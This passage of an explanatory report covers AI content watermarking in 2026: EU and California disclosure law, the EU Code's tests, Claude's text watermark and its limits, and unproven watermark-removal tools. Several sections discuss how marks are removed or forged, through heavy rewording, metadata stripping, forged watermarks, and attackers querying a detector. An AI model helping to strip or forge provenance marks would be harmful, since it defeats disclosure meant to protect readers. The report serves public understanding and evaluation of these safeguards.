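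Checking both layers also requires the right detector, and most companies' detectors recognise only their own marks. In August 2026 Indicator and WITNESS looked for public detectors from 13 companies that generate images, video or sound, and found none for seven of them. Of the detectors they found, only one identified all the images from its own company's generator. A newsroom that wanted to compare every manifest with every possible watermark would have to upload the picture to several services, and still could not check for some watermarks.

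Each layer also adds something to forge. A false watermark can make a genuine photograph look synthetic, as the Maryland group showed, and a soft-binding collision can attach the wrong history to it. The hard binding limits the damage because adding a watermark changes the pixels, so the photographer's manifest would no longer match the altered copy. A photographer who had kept the signed original could produce it, but viewers who see only the altered copy, without its manifest, would have no reason to ask for the original.

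Young and colleagues raise another problem with AI detectors that applies equally to layered marks. The better a system works, the more people trust it, so each fake it misses does more harm. If platforms labelled 95 per cent of AI-generated posts, an unlabelled post would deserve more trust than it does today, and a deceiver would gain more by getting a fake into the remaining 5 per cent.

On balance, a second layer is worth having, provided that the validator compares the two layers and tells the user when they conflict. Even with both layers, a missing mark is not evidence that a picture is real. Platforms that follow Microsoft's advice and show only high-confidence results will mislead fewer people, but they will have no result to show for most compressed copies. Showing weaker matches would cover more pictures but produce more mistakes, and Young and colleagues would reserve those matches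 for investigators who know how they can fail.

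## Legal duties and unproven claims of removal, 2026

For years, Google, Meta and OpenAI decided for themselves how to mark AI-generated content and how durable the marks should be. Since August 2026, laws in the European Union and California have set a standard for these companies.

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires companies whose systems generate sound, images, video or text to mark the output in a form that software can read and make it detectable as artificial. Their methods must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible", taking account of the type of content, the cost and the state of the art. "Interoperable" here means that one company's marks should work with other companies' systems.

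California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, covers images, video and sound but not text. Companies whose generators have more than a million monthly users must mark the output with a hidden disclosure that is "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, to the extent it is technically feasible".

Both laws require only what is feasible, although the word "permanent" recalls the record companies' 1997 demand for a mark that nobody could remove without ruining the recording. A mark that a determined person can remove may still comply if nobody knows how to make a better one. Neither law specifies whether removal must be difficult for an ordinary user or for somebody with an attack like UnMarker. A vendor who advertises a "compliant" watermark is therefore claiming much less than one who advertises a permanent one.

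Legislators in both places changed the start dates late. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in July, kept 2 August as the general start date but gave systems already on the market until 2 December. A 2025 amendment had moved California's start date from 1 January to 2 August 2026.

### The tests in the EU Code

The details are in the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which around 190 organisations had signed by the summer, by Anthropic's count. Signing doesn't show that a company obeys the law, because under the July regulation such codes "do not grant a presumption of conformity".

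Signatories normally have to put two marks on a file, signed metadata and an invisible watermark. Plain text can't hold metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and texts under 200 tokens don't need one. Signatories must test their marks before launch and regularly afterwards.

| Test | What the Code specifies | What it leaves to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered content | Measure error rates on material of different lengths and subjects, both marked and unmarked | Which error rate is low enough |
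| Ordinary handling | Compression, screenshots, cropping, paraphrase, translation and back, filming a screen, and others | How severe each change should be |
| Deliberate attack | Copying, removing, regenerating and modifying the mark | The attacker's skill, budget, knowledge and access |

The Code names kinds of attack but doesn't specify an attacker, so each company chooses what it considers "plausible real-world threats" for its type of content. That choice can greatly affect the result. Jovanović and colleagues showed that the same rewording program rarely removed a text watermark when the attacker was unprepared, but usually did when the attacker had prepared cheaply. Both attackers are plausible, so a company could report either result.

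The Code measures resistance to attack by whether the system can detect that somebody has tampered with a mark or used it to misrepresent where content came from. That makes sense for copying and forgery, but a successful removal leaves no mark to examine.

Under the Code, companies test against internal benchmarks and industry practice until recognised benchmarks exist. They may bring in independent experts but don't have to, so one company can choose the threats, run the tests and judge the results. Canon also wrote its own list of threats for its 2007 certificate, but an outside laboratory then tested the product.

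The drafters left so much open because no agreed benchmark existed and designers tend to adjust their marks to pass any fixed list of attacks, as they could with StirMark. National authorities can also demand a company's documentation and access to its detector. But the Code doesn't oblige companies to publish their results, so a customer may never learn what kind of attacker the company planned for.

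### Claude's watermark

Anthropic signed the Code in July and announced in August that it would watermark text from its Claude models. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes the method as a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, which changes only the source of randomness used to choose each word. Anthropic compares this to a board game in which the players take their moves from the digits of pi instead of rolling a die. The game is just as unpredictable for the players, but someone who knows the digits can recognise it afterwards.

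Anthropic is frank about the limits:

- Short passages give the detector little to work with.
- Facts and code leave few free choices.
- If Claude corrects only the grammar of somebody's draft, the mark exists only in the corrections, which may be too few to detect.
- Light editing probably won't remove the mark completely, but replacing every word will.
- The detector can estimate only whether Claude was involved. It cannot confirm that a person wrote a text or recognise another company's model.

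Anthropic's explanation gives no detection rate, no false positive rate and no text length at which the detector becomes dependable. The experiments it cites, including Google DeepMind's comparison of users' ratings, concern the quality of the writing, so a teacher could not work out from them how often the detector would flag a student who had never used Claude. But Anthropic never called the mark unbreakable, and its description is far more careful than what Sony and Adobe told camera buyers in 2022.

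By early December, the support page *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 models with text watermarks, including several older models that had to comply by 2 December. For six of these, the watermark may be unreliable if a developer changes certain default settings, so some customers will weaken it without meaning to. The page still gave no error rate.

Anthropic lists paraphrase and translation among the reasons Claude's text may lack a detectable mark. The Code counts both as ordinary handling that marks should survive. Anthropic isn't necessarily breaking its commitment, because the Code requires this only "to the extent technically feasible". But a reader who knows only that Anthropic has signed a code requiring robustness to paraphrase would expect more than Anthropic promises.

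### What a detected mark means

Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) pointed out that press officers who use Claude to tidy, translate or format their own drafts could end up with documents marked as AI. Anthropic's explanation, published two days later, addresses part of this worry, since a lightly corrected draft leaves little room for a watermark. But Claude chooses every word of a translation, so a press release that a person wrote in French and Claude translated into English will carry the watermark throughout. The detector will correctly report the watermark, but readers would be wrong to conclude that an AI composed the announcement.

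Masnick (2026), in *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter*, fears that people will use the mark to accuse sensible users of AI of cheating, because it shows whether AI was used but not how. He adds that the Code doesn't require marks on text that a model has only cleaned up or translated, and that Anthropic marks it anyway. Small businesses and Reddit users raised a similar objection, according to the copyright research centre CREATe. Masnick concedes that it would be hard for Anthropic to separate such text from text that must be marked. He is less convinced by Anthropic's explanation that it marks text worldwide because it has no durable way to limit the watermark to Europe.

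On its support page, Anthropic warns that a detected mark is "not fully conclusive", but this warning is about how to interpret a correct result. A detector can also report a mark in a text that Claude never touched, and readers would need a published false positive rate to know how often to expect that.

### Removal tools without proof

Programs that promised to remove Claude's watermark appeared within days of the announcement. SC Media's *Market for AI watermark removal tools emerges after Anthropic's Claude update* (2026) reported that by 13 August one free project had more than 4,500 "stars", or bookmarks from users of the code-sharing site GitHub. Six days later, Stanciuc's *Anthropic's AI watermark already has removal tools* (2026) put the leading project above 14,000 stars. Gizmodo's *People Are Rushing to Find Ways to Remove Claude's AI Text Watermark* reported that searches for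 removers had risen 60 per cent in a week.

The security news site BleepingComputer, whose investigation SC Media summarised, found that almost none of the makers of watermark removal tools could prove their tools worked. Many tools only deleted metadata or hidden characters, and Claude's text watermark uses neither. Removing a watermark that lies in the choice of words requires rewriting much of the text, and some developers admitted this part of their tools did not work yet.

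Sellers and customers could not have checked whether a watermark had been removed, because Anthropic had not released a detector. Some early users may have been treating text from unmarked models, which had no watermark to remove, since on 14 August Anthropic was still writing about what "future Claude models" would do.

Software that claims to recognise AI writing can't replace the missing watermark detector. Anthropic explains that such programs look for habits of style, such as favourite phrases, because their makers don't have its watermark key. A seller who shows that a treated essay passes one of these programs has shown only that the style changed, and the watermark may still be there.

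Even with the right detector, a removal claim is easy to get wrong. If the detector finds the mark in 80 of 100 untouched watermarked texts of a certain length, a tool that does nothing could appear to have removed it from the other 20. A fair test has to start with texts in which the detector has already found the mark, run them through the tool, check that their meaning hasn't changed, and count every failure. Jovanović and colleagues could measure removal properly because they had added the watermarks to open models themselves and so had the keys.

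Stanciuc reports that a researcher at ETH Zurich expects there will always be ways to remove the mark. This general claim is well supported, since Anthropic accepts that a complete rewrite removes the mark and Zhang and colleagues proved a similar result for watermarks in general. But it is not evidence that any particular removal product works, just as a theorem about robustness is not evidence that a particular watermark is robust.

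A claim to have broken a scheme needs the same kind of evidence as a claim that nobody can break it. Both need to specify the exact version and the test conditions, and to report results that others can reproduce. ElcomSoft met this standard with its forged Canon and Nikon photographs. The attacker's claim is easier to prove, because one reproducible forgery disproves "nobody can forge this", while no number of failed attempts can prove it.

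Reporters in China tested part of such a claim. Chinese rules require AI companies to put hidden labels in the metadata of generated files, and forbid anyone to remove them maliciously or supply tools for doing so. *几块钱抹掉AI生成图水印绕过平台！去AI标识工具藏风险* (尹, 2026) describes how reporters for *Southern Metropolis Daily* found removal tools on sale second-hand for between 1 and 10 yuan. They generated pictures of handmade jewellery and posted them on several platforms, all of which labelled them as AI within ten minutes. When they treated the same pictures with the tools and reposted them, the labels did not appear. A customer asked their invented shop how to buy the earrings.

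This before-and-after comparison is good evidence that the tools defeated the platforms' labelling. Specialists told the reporters that routine checks rely mostly on metadata because examining the pixels of every upload would cost too much. One of them, Zheng Jianpeng of a compliance company in Shenzhen, said a true hidden watermark would survive the treatment. He may be right about these cheap tools, but the article describes no test with a watermark detector, so his claim was as unproven as the removal claims for Claude.

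### Who should be able to run the detector

Claude's watermark is a version of a published method, so its design is largely public. Kerckhoffs's principle recommends keeping only the key secret. Few people would argue for publishing the key, because anyone who had it could produce text with Claude's mark. The dispute is about the detector, which Anthropic could offer as an online service that holds the key and checks texts that people submit.

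Companies have a security reason not to offer a public detector. An attacker who can query one learns whether each attempt at removal or forgery has worked, and can discard the failures. Masnick's fear of false accusations is a separate reason, since anyone with a grudge could use a public detector.

Secrecy also means that outsiders cannot measure the error rate, sellers of removal tools can make claims that outsiders cannot check, and accused writers cannot run the test. On 20 November, *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* (Stellman, 2026) reported that most people still had no way to test for the mark. Secrecy gives companies only limited protection in return, because an attacker willing to reword a text heavily doesn't need a detector.

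The dispute hardly arises for files. Anyone can use the page *Check if a file was made with Claude*, which runs in the user's browser and checks files, but not text, for a signed manifest. Checking a signature requires only the public key, so the page does not help anyone forge one.

The Code generally requires a free public detector wherever the public may see the content. It makes an exception for watermarks in plain text, on the grounds that they are less reliable and could give misleading results. Companies may restrict detectors for these watermarks to verified experts until better methods become standard. A company that relies on this exception is in effect accepting that its text detector is not yet dependable enough for the public, so buyers have reason to doubt any claim that the same detector is almost infallible. California also requires a free public detector for images, video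 and sound, and lets companies limit access when there is a demonstrable risk to their systems.

Supervised access is a middle option between a secret detector and a public one, in which a company lets selected outsiders run the detector but keeps the key. The Code requires this whenever a company restricts its text detector, and the Code's list of experts includes regulators, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers and educational organisations. In December 2026, Anthropic was offering this access as a private preview to these groups and to selected businesses that must check their own output. Applicants fill in a request form, and Anthropic says it plans to widen access over time.

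The Code requires that independent researchers get this access free and with no limit on the number of requests, so they could measure the missing false alarm rate. If a detector raises no false alarm on n human texts, a tester can be about 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 therefore takes 3,000 human texts without a false alarm, and showing that it is below 3 in 100,000 takes 100,000. Essays written before chatbots existed would be suitable, because nobody could dispute that people wrote them.

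Supervised access works as a check only if the researchers can publish what they find. SDMI also let outsiders use its detector in 2000, but winners had to keep their attacks secret to collect the prize money. The company processes applications, so it has some influence over who becomes a tester.

Supervision does less for people who face an accusation. A university can qualify for access to Claude's detector and run it on a student's essay, but the student cannot get access. The Code gives the student some protection by requiring companies to provide, on request, a digitally signed copy of any result with a hash of the submitted text and the time of the test. The student could use this copy to confirm that the university tested the right essay and did not alter the result. To argue that the result was a false alarm, the student would need the detector's false positive rate.
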